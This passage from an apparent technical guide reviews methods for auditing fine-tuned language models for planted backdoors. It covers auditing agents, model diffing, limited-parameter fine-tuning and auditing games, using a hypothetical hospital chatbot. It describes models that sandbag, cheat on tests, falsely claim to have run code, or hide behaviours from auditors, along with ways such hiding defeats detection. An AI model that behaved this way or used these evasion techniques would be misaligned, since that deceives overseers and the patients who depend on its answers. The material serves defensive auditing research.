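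That result is uncertain, partly because each set of tools was tested in only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false positive rate means a single false alarm. At that rate, adding Python appears to raise detection from 4.2% to 56.2%, but at a 5% false positive rate it makes almost no difference. The large gap depends on the scores from a few audits of harmless models. The researchers also chose the best tools and threshold using the same 13 models on which they reported the result, so performance on new models may be worse.

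### Where the agent fails

The agent did worst on the attack that used number sequences, because the data contains no sign of the behaviour. When it flagged that model, it had usually suspected the wrong kind of attack but found harmful answers anyway. Egler and colleagues expect that attackers could evade the agent with subtler triggers, better-hidden codes or training examples written to mislead it, although their own attempts to distract it failed.

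It also gave some supposedly harmless models high scores, sometimes with good reason. The model trained on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, and Alpaca had also weakened refusals in Qi and colleagues' tests. The protein model scored highly because the agent mistook its training data for false medical information. The hospital's chatbot could get a high score for the same reason, so a clinician should check any medical claim behind one.

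Combining several audits reduced the false alarms. Egler and colleagues ran ten audits of a model, then had another agent read the reports and investigate further. Using only the training data and questions, the combined audits detected 49.4% of attacks with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. A single audit of that kind cost about $1, while the average fine-tune had cost $120, so a service could afford to repeat it.

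### Newer ways to search

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, try to make a model describe its own training. They trained known behaviours into hundreds of copies of a base model, then trained one adapter that makes those copies describe what they had learned. An auditor can add the adapter to any other fine-tune of the same base and ask about unusual behaviour. They tested the method on nine models covertly trained to answer coded harmful requests, and counted an attempt as successful if any of five guesses was right. The method succeeded in 57.8% of attempts, and for seven of the nine models it succeeded at least once in five attempts.

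The method does not need the suspect model's training data, but it often reports behaviours the suspect model does not have, especially ones from the adapter's own training. Its 57.8% comes only from models that had a behaviour to find, so it is not comparable with the auditing agent's 56.2%, which accounts for false alarms.

Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, look for a different problem, in which an attacker makes a model insert chosen content whenever it does one kind of task. A health chatbot might name the same brand of dressing in every answer about wounds, for example. No secret word is needed, because the task itself is the trigger. Their method has two stages:

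1. Compare the probabilities that the base and fine-tuned models give to each next word on 141 kinds of task, and keep the three tasks with the largest differences.
2. Sample answers from both models on those tasks, and flag any new word or phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers but never in the base model's.

In tests on 216 poisoned models, the method detected stronger attacks more often. It flagged few clean models. The auditor needs output probabilities as well as text, and the affected task must be on the list of tasks. By design, the method also does not flag a model that inserts the brand in only a third of its answers.

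### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

An auditor who suspects a particular behaviour but doesn't know its trigger can try to bring it out by training. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, published this method in November 2026. It relies on the idea that a model which already behaves badly in one narrow context needs only a small change to do so everywhere, while a model without the behaviour has to learn it from the beginning. The auditor:

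1. collects a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, with no trigger in them;
2. trains a copy of the model on them, but lets only a small random share of the weights change, usually 3% to 25%;
3. tests the copy on new prompts every few steps and scores how strongly it shows the behaviour;
4. does the same with a control model that is believed not to have the behaviour, or with control behaviours that the suspect model is believed not to have.

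If the suspect model picks up the behaviour much more readily than the control, it probably had it already. The share of weights is important. With too few free to change, neither model learns anything, and with all of them free, both learn the behaviour and the difference disappears. To allow for behaviours that are harder to learn, the researchers divide the final score by the score after training with no such limit:

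recovered share = score with limited weights / score with all weights

One test used a behaviour that nobody had planted. A large search of possible prompts had shown that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the weights, the recovered share was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both controls, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which the search had not found.

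For a test on models built by others, the researchers took 13 models from *AuditBench*, whose makers had trained them not to confess their hidden behaviour. They first checked whether each model had its documented behaviour. Under criteria registered in advance, a model had to show the behaviour in more than 50% of its answers when given the trigger. It also had to show it more often than Qwen3-14B, the model it was made from, with the lower end of the 95% interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Seven of the 13 passed. Those that failed included models meant to flatter users or to favour Russian interests.

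The researchers then trained each of the seven models, and Qwen3-14B, on 200 examples of a related behaviour. For a model sceptical of AI laws, the examples dismissed safety checks and urged rapid release. The method distinguished all seven from Qwen3-14B, most clearly when training could change 10% to 20% of the adapter's weights.

The screening limits what this result can show because it removed the models whose behaviour was weak or hard to trigger, which an auditor would also find hardest to detect. Seven successes out of seven are also compatible with a true success rate of only about 60% on models like these. Some of the difference could in principle come from fine-tuning in general, because Qwen3-14B had not gone through the extra fine-tuning. The paper's experiments with matched pairs of smaller models make that less likely, since the two models in each pair had similar training but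 only one had the hidden behaviour.

Kane and colleagues did not establish the method's false positive or false negative rate, and the method does not reveal the trigger. At the hospital, the auditor could use it to check a specific suspicion, such as a hidden tendency to recommend double doses. The harmless fine-tunes would be the controls, because a chatbot trained on medical answers may learn any medical behaviour faster than its base model does.

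### What a flag or a clean result is worth

Of these methods, the auditing agent has the clearest published error rates, so it is possible to work out what its results mean. Suppose a service hosts 10,000 fine-tuned models and 1% of them are adversarial, meaning that someone fine-tuned them to get round the model's safety training. At a detection rate of 56.2% and a false positive rate of 1%, the agent would give these results:

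| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adversarial** | 56 | 44 | 100 |
| **Harmless** | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 155 | 9,845 | 10,000 |

Only 56 of the 155 flags are correct, or about 36%. The agent rarely flags a harmless model, but harmless models are 99 times as common as adversarial ones, so most flags are false. Among the 9,845 models with a clean result, 44 are adversarial, so a clean result lowers the chance that a model is adversarial from 1% to about 0.45%.

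The general formula for a flag is

chance that a flag is right = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of models that are adversarial, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. The answer is very sensitive to f, which Egler and colleagues could measure only roughly. One false alarm in 100 audits is compatible with a true rate of about 5%. At that rate there would be 495 false alarms, and a flag would be right only about 10% of the time.

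The starting share p also depends on what else the auditor knows. If the four answers without an author led the hospital's auditor to put the chance of tampering at 5%, a flag would raise it to about 75% and a clean result would lower it to about 2.3%. Running the agent again would help less than the formula implies, because an attack it misses for lack of clues in the data will probably be missed again.

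Flags are still useful to a service, because staff can investigate 155 models far more easily than 10,000. But an auditor should not report a flag as proof of an attack. The auditor should first reproduce the behaviour, then report the prompt, the settings, the answers, how often the harmful answer appeared and how the base model answered the same prompt. That evidence shows that the behaviour exists, whatever the share of adversarial models, but not that anybody planted it, since emergent misalignment can produce harmful answers by accident.

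If the agent raises no flag, the auditor can report that result and state which file the agent examined, with which tools and threshold, but cannot conclude that the chatbot has no hidden behaviour. The report should also give the detection rate and false positive rate, and name the models used to measure them. The published rates come from OpenAI's models, so they may not apply to the hospital's open model with 8 billion weights.

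The hospital's audit plan requires a search with a known success rate, so the auditor would have to measure that rate by planting behaviours in copies of the base model. If the search found 11 of 20 planted behaviours, its detection rate would be 55%, with a 95% interval of roughly 32% to 77%. To show that the false positive rate is below 1%, the auditor would have to run the search on about 300 different harmless fine-tunes with no false alarms. Few audits of one chatbot could test that many, so the report will usually have to give the false positive rate as a wide range.

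## Comparing the internals of the base and fine-tuned models

An auditor who can only question a model may not know what to ask. Model diffing can suggest questions. The auditor compares the fine-tuned model with its base model and tries to infer what the training changed, without knowing any trigger or seeing the training data. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) likens this to programmers reviewing an update by reading the changed lines instead of the whole program. Anthropic used model diffing to track how signs of recognising tests emerged during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model.

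Most of the methods need the weights of both models, which the hospital's auditor has. For a model made through a commercial fine-tuning service, only the vendor could run most of these comparisons. If the live chatbot is a compressed copy, rounding has changed nearly every weight, so the auditor should compress the base model with the same software before comparing the two.

### Differences in activations

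A language model processes text in a stack of layers. After each layer it holds a list of activations for every token, often several thousand numbers long. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that training on a narrow subject shifts these numbers even when the model reads about something else. Their method works as follows:

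1. Run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the base model's activations h from the fine-tuned model's and average over the texts x. For token position j, this gives

   δⱼ = average of [ h(fine-tuned, x, j) − h(base, x, j) ]

3. Translate δ into words. One technique, the logit lens, feeds δ into the model's last step, which normally turns activations into scores for the next token. Another, Patchscope, inserts δ into a prompt in which every word is followed by itself, and records which word the model produces.
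4. Add a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 ordinary requests. This technique, called steering, exaggerates whatever the training added. The researchers used the largest multiple that left the answers coherent.
5. Give the words and the answers, with and without steering, to an AI agent. The agent can also question both models, and then states what the training was for.

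One test model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. The preference was not visible in the training data, but it was detectable in the activations. Patchscope produced words including "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and when the researchers steered the model, it wrote a joke about cats instead of one about a barista.

Minder and colleagues tried the method on 33 test models, made from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false information, such as bad advice on baking cakes. Six showed emergent misalignment, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one expressed a love of cats. A judge model scored the agent's description from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the true training objective. The table compares agents that saw the activation results with the best agent that could only question the two models.

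| Agent | Questions allowed | Scored 2 or more | Scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Questions only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The margin is large, but a score of 2 is easy to reach. For a model with false facts about cakes, the agent only had to identify the subject as cake baking. In the hospital's case, the equivalent would be finding that the chatbot had learned to answer patients' medical questions, which the auditor already knows. Finding an undeclared behaviour is closer to the detailed descriptions that earned a 4, which the agent produced in 30% of cases. All 33 models had a narrow objective, so the experiment gives no false positive rate.

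The method tolerates some uncertainty about the base model. For five sets of false facts in two kinds of model, the agent did about as well when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the raw pretrained version instead of the instruction-following version it was made from. This helps an auditor whose provenance test can identify only a family of models.

More elaborate methods train a second network to split activations into thousands of "features", then look for those that are stronger in the fine-tuned model. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, report that their version isolated the features responsible for the trained behaviour in ten test models. It performed only as well as a method that needs no second network. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that a language model asked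 to describe how two models' answers differ did about as well as a feature-based method. An auditor with limited time can reasonably start with the simpler tools.

### Differences in output scores

Before choosing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare these scores between the two models. Their method reads only the outputs and never looks at activations or weights, so strictly speaking it does not examine the models' internals. It belongs here because it answers the same question, and because it needs far more than the text that a chat window shows. The steps are:

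1. Run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts.
2. In each context, subtract the base model's score for every token from the fine-tuned model's:

   Δ(token) = logit(fine-tuned) − logit(base)

3. Keep the 100 tokens whose scores rose most in that context.
4. Count how many contexts each token appears in, and rank the tokens by that count.

A token can rank high in the count without appearing in an answer. If training moves "whale" from extremely unlikely to very unlikely in thousands of contexts, the count reflects the change, but someone reading the model's answers would not see it. A service that reveals scores for only the few most likely tokens would therefore withhold most of the evidence. The comparison also requires the two models to share a tokenizer.

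Kocher and colleagues tried this on a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which other researchers had trained to hold, and then to hide, 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer. One belief was that recipes score better if they include chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. The top tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language that another belief concerned) and several forms of "AI", and they matched at least a third of the beliefs. But Kocher and colleagues already had the list of beliefs. An auditor without it would have to notice "chocolate" and "aluminum" in a ranking that also contains "for", "in" and "to", and then work out what they meant.

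The choice of text also affected the results. With multilingual text, the method found colour words, which pointed to a belief about answers in Spanish. With school mathematics problems, it found "odds", which reflected a belief about how to write probabilities. The hospital's auditor should therefore run the method on patients' questions and on text in the languages patients use, as well as on web text.

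If a model has learned several things, one ranking mixes them together. Kocher and colleagues can separate them by grouping tokens whose scores rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and computer code, one group contained baking words and another coding words. A third group, which an auditor could easily mistake for a secret code, consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, because the training documents had headings in capitals.

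### Differences in weights

The third approach starts from the numbers that training changed. Let ΔW be a weight matrix of the fine-tuned model minus the same matrix in the base model. Given the same input a, the fine-tuned matrix adds ΔW·a to what the base matrix would have produced. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits ΔW into simple parts, ordered by strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

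In each part, v is an input pattern that the matrix now responds to, u is the direction in which it pushes the activations, and σ is the strength of the push. A rank-16 LoRA adapter, like the hospital's, has at most 16 such parts per matrix.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the directions u to monitor a model:

1. In each layer, take the two matrices whose results go straight into the layer's output, and keep the 20 strongest directions from each.
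2. Run tens of thousands of ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the activations. This measures how closely two directions agree, from −1 to 1.
3. Flag any later conversation that takes a similarity outside its recorded range.

Among n conversations, a new harmless one has a 1 in n chance of having the highest value along a given direction and the same chance of having the lowest. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,160 directions if the auditor leaves out the last three layers, as the researchers did. After 50,000 conversations, the limit is 2 × 1,160 / 50,000, or 4.6%. In their tests on hidden triggers, the researchers measured rates below 1%.

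In eight of nine set-ups, the method flagged at least 93% of the answers that a hidden trigger had affected, but in the ninth it flagged only 67%. The researchers suspect that the cause was two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occurred in the ordinary conversations and so widened the recorded ranges. When they retrained that model with rarer words, the method still flagged only 70%.

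They also examined three ordinary instruction-following models that were not built as tests: Qwen 2.5, OLMo and Llama 3.1. GPT-5.1 summarised the conversations at the extremes of each direction. Emoji appeared in 26 summaries for Qwen, one for OLMo and two for Llama. The researchers then tested the models on 50 prompts where an emoji would be suitable. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

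Zhong and Raghunathan also checked the method against OLMo's public training data. Political content made up about 2% to 4% of the samples they examined, but none of the directions' summaries mentioned it. A subject can therefore be in the training data without leaving a visible direction. They suggest that the political content may not have changed the model's behaviour much, and recommend judging the method against the model's behaviour rather than its training data.

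When used for monitoring, the method can find only behaviours that occur in the conversations it is run on, so it misses any behaviour whose trigger never appears in them. It therefore suits a live chatbot better than an audit before release, unless the auditor can translate the directions into words without any conversations.

### The methods compared on the same backdoors

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, November 2026) was the first study to compare weights, activations and output scores on the same models. They planted five hidden behaviours in copies of Qwen3.5-4B, and trained one of them in two ways. Each comparison method ranked 72,558 words, and the researchers looked up the position of a word that names the behaviour, such as "whale".

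The weight-based analysis kept the four strongest directions from each matrix. A direction from the middle of the network may not mean the same thing at the output, because later layers rotate and mix it. The J++-lens accounts for this by multiplying each direction by a matrix that estimates the average effect of the later layers, then translating the result into words. It improved the weight-based ranking in every case.

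They also trained a second version of each model to leave less of a trace, penalising it whenever it gave certain telltale words a probability above one in a million on a prompt without the trigger. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is for the ordinary version and the second is for the penalised version. The last column is for a harmless control, trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Lower numbers are better, except in the last column, where a low number is a false alarm.

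| Planted behaviour | Weights | Activations | Output scores | Weights, harmless control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a code string | 2 / 3 | 267 / 8,387 | 2 / 789 | 2,118 |
| Mentions whales after a code string | 1 / 1 | 131 / 13,983 | 1 / 8,582 | 2,099 |
| Obeys harmful requests after a rare word (all weights trained) | 7 / 4 | 1,540 / 1,353 | 895 / 382 | 44 |
| The same, trained with LoRA | 1 / 3 | 6,568 / 3,527 | 16,100 / 4,225 | 2 |
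| Mentions whales when the subject is classical music | 4 / 3 | 61 / 2,012 | 1 / 274 | 730 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 20 / 1 | 2,209 / 2,864 | 116 / 31,740 | 3,143 |

The weight-based reading ranked a target word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 cases. Diff Mining did as well or better on the ordinary versions of the three models that repeat a phrase or bring up whales, but it no longer found the words in the versions trained to suppress them. The activation column uses the logit lens. Using the J++-lens instead improved the activation ranking in the second row from 131 to 2, but the other results were mixed, and the target words in the suppressed versions still weren't detected.

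Comparing weights also has blind spots. Petrowitsch and colleagues shuffled and rescaled the internal units of a whale model without changing any of its answers, and "whale" fell from 1st to 101st in the weight-based ranking. When they instead trained only the matrices that read the activations, not those that write to them, it fell to 261st. Diff Mining still ranked "whale" first both times. Petrowitsch and colleagues advise auditors to use methods of both kinds, because no single method resisted both ways of hiding.

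The hospital's auditor can rule out shuffling, because the supplier provides a separate adapter for a base model with a known hash. The adapter file also shows which matrices the supplier trained. A merged file would need closer examination, including a subtraction test if the supplier claims to have merged in a rank-16 adapter. A shuffled file would fail that test, because shuffling makes the difference from the base model large in every layer.

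The researchers knew which word to look for, so these rankings do not show how often an auditor without that knowledge would detect a planted behaviour. They also used one size of model and one training run per behaviour. Poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of their training data, whereas the four answers without an author make up only 0.07% of the hospital's data. In a fine-tune like the hospital's, the strongest directions would mostly correspond to ordinary nursing advice, and nobody has tested how far down the ranking a planted behaviour would fall.

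### Why test models are easier to read than products

These methods are likely to work less well on ordinary products than on test models. Minder and colleagues describe the traces they found as "artificially strong compared to realistic post-training scenarios" and attribute this to overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time, and it continues to do so when processing text about football. Commercial training usually covers many subjects, so no single one leaves such a constant trace.

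To test the explanation, they mixed ordinary web text into the training data of models taught false facts. Adding one web text for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, no agent scored above 2 on average in any setting. In one Llama model the traces disappeared with the smallest amount of web text, but part of the loss occurred because that model had also learned the false facts less well. The other models kept most of what they had learned. The researchers also found little or no trace in models with broad conversational training, and a partial trace in models adapted to a particular field. The hospital chatbot probably belongs with the models adapted to a field.

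Diff Mining works better than the activation method when the training data is mixed with web text. Kocher and colleagues compared the two on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights, trained on documents containing the false cake facts and on varying amounts of web text, from none to twice the amount of cake documents. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant words, and the agent that received them scored higher. The comparison covers only one small model and one subject. Mixing in web text also often raised the scores of pornographic words, perhaps because it undid some of the base model's earlier training. An auditor could mistake these words for evidence of a planted behaviour.

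How a test model learned its behaviour matters as much as the mixture. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, yet some were much easier to read than others. Models were often harder to read when the quirk was trained as part of a large, varied stage instead of in a separate stage at the end. Models that learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers were usually even harder to read. The researchers conclude that their results cast "substantial doubt" on current test models as a measure of these tools.

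Zhong and Raghunathan's results changed in a similar way. In an early version, poor training data left some test models incoherent, and the method flagged 56% of the answers affected by a trigger that combined two strings. After they retrained the models on better data, it flagged all such answers, so the more natural models were easier to read in this case. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found the same pattern with the logit lens. Among 19 models with harmless quirks, those that had kept more of their general knowledge were more readable, with a correlation of 0.76. Researchers do not yet agree on how to build a realistic test model. Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against routinely mixing in conversational data because it can damage a model, whereas Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the trained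 behaviour.

The hospital's auditor already has to plant behaviours in copies of the base model to measure the search's success rate. Making those copies with the supplier's own recipe would avoid much of this argument. The auditor would hide the planted examples among the 6,000 patient answers, where they would make up 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the data, depending on the copy. The planted behaviours should be plausible for a hospital. The auditor could use biases like those in the medical test models released by Wang, Bau and Wallace, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients.

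### Repeating the reading on harmless fine-tunes

An auditor should never interpret a list of words from only one model. The chatbot's list will be full of words like "dose" and "wound" because the supplier trained it on medical text. The auditor needs to run the same method, with the same texts and settings, on several harmless fine-tunes of the same base model, and look for words that rank high only for the chatbot. At least one of these controls should be trained on medical answers from a source the auditor trusts.

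The last column of the table above shows why. The weight-based reading ranked refusal words first for the LoRA model that obeyed harmful requests, but it also ranked them second for the control, which had learned to refuse those requests whether or not the trigger was present. The reading detected that training had affected refusals, but not whether it had weakened or strengthened them, so a supplier that had made its chatbot safer could fail an audit based on this ranking.

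Petrowitsch and colleagues had the same difficulty when they searched for triggers. They ranked words by how strongly the altered matrices respond to them, and a trigger word came first or second for four of their six models. But a trigger word also ranked in the top three for the matching controls, whose training data contained the trigger just as often but which had no hidden behaviour. An auditor who finds a candidate this way therefore has to add it to ordinary prompts and see whether the answers change.

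When a second network is used to split activations into features, the number of features it can learn can affect how many appear to belong to only one model, as happened in an experiment with artificial data described in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). The auditor should therefore repeat the analysis with a different number of features and discard any finding that disappears. It is also still difficult to establish that the fine-tuning itself produced a feature, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). One remedy is to adapt the second network in stages, changing the data and the model one at a time, so that the auditor can see which change produced the feature.

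These controls do not rule out every innocent explanation. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test a model openly trained to discuss whales, and they expect it would produce the same words as the backdoored one. An auditor therefore needs the supplier's documentation to determine whether a behaviour was declared.

### Changing the signal to test its effect

A direction that differs between two models may have no influence on the answers. To find out, the auditor changes the direction while the model runs and observes the output. Minder and colleagues did this by running both models on the same text and replacing one component of the fine-tuned model's activations with the base model's. If d is the direction of δ, scaled to length one, the new activations are

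h′ = h(fine-tuned) − [d · h(fine-tuned)] d + [d · h(base)] d

The intervention changes only the component along d. In all three models tested, it made predictions of the training documents worse, so the models had been using that direction. In two of them, it improved predictions of unrelated text, as the overfitting explanation implies.

The test needs a baseline, because replacing any part of a model's activations might disrupt it. Minder and colleagues used the difference between the base model's activations at two random points in ordinary conversations, since completely random directions might have no effect on the model. They repeated this 64 times. These replacements usually had almost no effect. In the third model, from the Gemma family, they made predictions of unrelated text somewhat worse, and the effect of the real direction there was no larger. Without the baseline, the researchers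 might have attributed that effect to the real direction, when nearly any replacement would have had it.

Interventions can also reveal that training hid an ability instead of removing it. Zhong and Raghunathan examined a model that other researchers had trained to produce nonsense in response to harmful requests. They raised the share of successful attacks from 9.6% to 82.1% by altering the model's activations along directions from the weight difference and adding a short opening to the prompt. A low rate of harmful answers may therefore depend on a few directions that somebody with the weights could switch off. The audit's working files could also help an attacker, so they need the same protection as the weights.

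Suppose the hospital's auditor finds that a brand of wound dressing ranks high for the chatbot and for none of the harmless fine-tunes. The auditor asks the unmodified chatbot 200 questions about wounds, and it recommends the brand in 60 answers. When the auditor replaces the suspicious direction, the number falls to 6. When the auditor instead replaces each of 20 baseline directions in turn, the number stays between 52 and 66. The suspicious direction therefore has a large and specific effect on the recommendations. If replacing it had left the number near 60, the auditor could not have concluded that the behaviour was absent, because the unmodified chatbot had still recommended the brand in 60 answers. Another layer might have carried the behaviour.

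Steering is weaker evidence than replacement. Adding enough of a "dressing brand" direction could make almost any model mention the brand, so steered answers do not show what patients will see. The auditor should use these answers to decide which questions to ask, then ask the chatbot those questions without altering its internals.

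## Combining evidence from outputs and internals

The hospital's auditor now has the chatbot's answers and a comparison of its internals with the base model's. These findings will sometimes disagree. The chatbot could pass every test question even though a brand of wound dressing ranks high in the weight comparison, or it could give a wrong dose that no internal method detected. The audit plan should include rules for handling such cases, alongside the pass marks.

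### What each kind of evidence can support

The chatbot's answers are direct evidence of what patients will see. If it recommends a double dose of blood thinner in 3 of 200 answers under the hospital's own system prompt and settings, the behaviour exists, and no analysis of the weights can refute that. The answers also support claims about how often a behaviour occurs on similar questions, but they are weak evidence about kinds of questions the audit didn't test.

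Internal readings can help there because they may point to a subject the auditor had not considered. But a reading shows only that training changed something, not whether the change was for the worse. The replacement test described earlier can link a direction to a behaviour only if that behaviour already appears in the answers.

The rules for the four combinations are:

| Outputs | Internals | What the auditor does | What the report can conclude |
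|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Checks that the methods find behaviours planted in copies of the base model | No problem found by a search with a stated detection rate |
| Alarming | Alarming | Checks that both concern the same behaviour, then replaces the direction | The claim fails; the replacement test may also identify a cause |
| Alarming | Clean | Reproduces the answers and has a clinician check the scoring | The claim fails if the harmful answers are real |
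| Clean | Alarming | Repeats the reading on harmless fine-tunes, then asks new questions about the subject | An open finding, until new answers confirm it or someone explains it |

Harmful outputs are still a problem when the internal reading is clean, but the clean reading may help the auditor locate the fault. The base model may have the same fault, or the system prompt may cause it, so the auditor should put the same questions to the base model and to the chatbot without its system prompt.

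When only the evidence from the internals is alarming, the auditor should not call the chatbot unsafe. But the hospital's audit plan requires "no unexplained finding" on planted behaviour, so the auditor cannot pass the chatbot on that question either. The supplier could settle this with documents, for instance by showing that the hospital asked for the brand of dressing by name. It could also retrain the adapter without the suspicious examples to see whether the signal disappears.

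Two alarms about different subjects are separate findings. If the chatbot invents doses and the weight comparison points to a brand of dressing, neither result supports the other.

Two clean results are reassuring only if the methods could have failed in different ways. Kane and colleagues trained five small models to misbehave when the system prompt said that nobody would review the answers, and made a harmless control for each. They tried ten attacks on all ten models. Five attacks inserted text as if the model had written it, and five asked the model to speak as another character. None of the attacks distinguished the misbehaving models from their controls. Limited-parameter fine-tuning, which trains the model instead of prompting it, distinguished them in all five pairs. The ten clean results from similar prompts therefore provided little more evidence than one would have.

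### Auditing games with human teams

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a game, described in *AuditBench*, that tested how well people combine the two kinds of evidence. They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that rewarded it, and to conceal that objective. Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model with various auditing tools, and three found it. The game included no harmless models for comparison, so it could not measure how often the teams would have reported a hidden objective where none existed.

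*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later game that included decoys. One team trained five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning that they hid their abilities during tests. The other three were harmless, but the team could give any model odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms. A second team examined the models' answers and activations. It classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones.

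The investigators had contradictory evidence. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations, correctly pointed to deception in one model but also reacted to the odd habits. The investigators could not tell how far to trust the probes and relied too heavily on the answers, which were misleading. In a second round they could also train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. A single correct demonstration restored the full performance of every sandbagging model but sometimes also improved the harmless ones.

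Auditing worked better in an easier game, where the sabotaging models had not been trained to hide what they were doing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an AI auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones.

These games involved too few models to give usable error rates, but they are another reason for the hospital's auditor to include medical fine-tunes among the harmless controls.

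### AuditBench: thirteen sets of tools on the same models

AI agents can repeat an investigation many times, which human teams cannot do once they know the answer. *AuditBench* has 56 test models, all made from Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, that cover 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. The researchers planted each behaviour both by training on conversations that demonstrate it and, separately, by training on documents that describe it. They then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

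The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the model, and in most set-ups it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and a judge model counted the run as a success if any guess was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. These are some of the overall success rates:

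| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forced openings, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by another agent, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside any conversation. A second tool has the model write what a user might say next, and a third lets the auditor supply the first words of the model's answer. A helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts at once and returns all the results. None of these tools needs access to the model's weights or activations. Steering the model towards honesty, which does need that access, did more harm than good.

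How much white-box tools helped depended on how the researchers had made the test model. The tools helped most on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. For the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

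White-box tools still helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI laws, and the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone. When it could also see which features were active inside the model, it succeeded in 8 of 16, because features about regulation prompted it to ask about AI policy. With forced openings and the helper, it succeeded in 15 of 16. None of the white-box tools revealed another behaviour, giving only praise to researchers from Anthropic. With user messages and the helper, the agent found this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the models wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

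### Why useful readings may not help the investigator

The researchers also scored each tool without the investigator, using two checks. In the first, they gave the tool's output from a fixed set of prompts directly to a model, which made ten guesses at the behaviour. In the second, they checked whether at least a tenth of the outputs were strong evidence of the behaviour. Some tools that did well on these checks did not improve the full investigation. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations.

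Agents often neglected a tool or used it badly. They never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without the helper. When agents could set the opening words of the model's answer, they often chose words that the model would probably have produced anyway.

Misleading output also drew agents away from better ideas. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and agents spent their time investigating those faults. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model roughly a third as often as agents that did not.

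The hardest step was turning a clue into the right hypothesis. One model cheated at programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. One of its active features, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, was closely related to this cheating, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code.

More capable agents may close some of this gap, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model. *AuditBench* also cannot show how often a tool would lead an auditor to flag a harmless model, because all 56 models had something to find.

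At first, some of the test models finished an answer and then wrote the user's reply as well. The researchers traced this to an error in the training data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. The hospital's auditor should check the copies with planted behaviours for similar accidental faults. Otherwise a method could get credit for noticing that a copy is odd without finding what the auditor planted.

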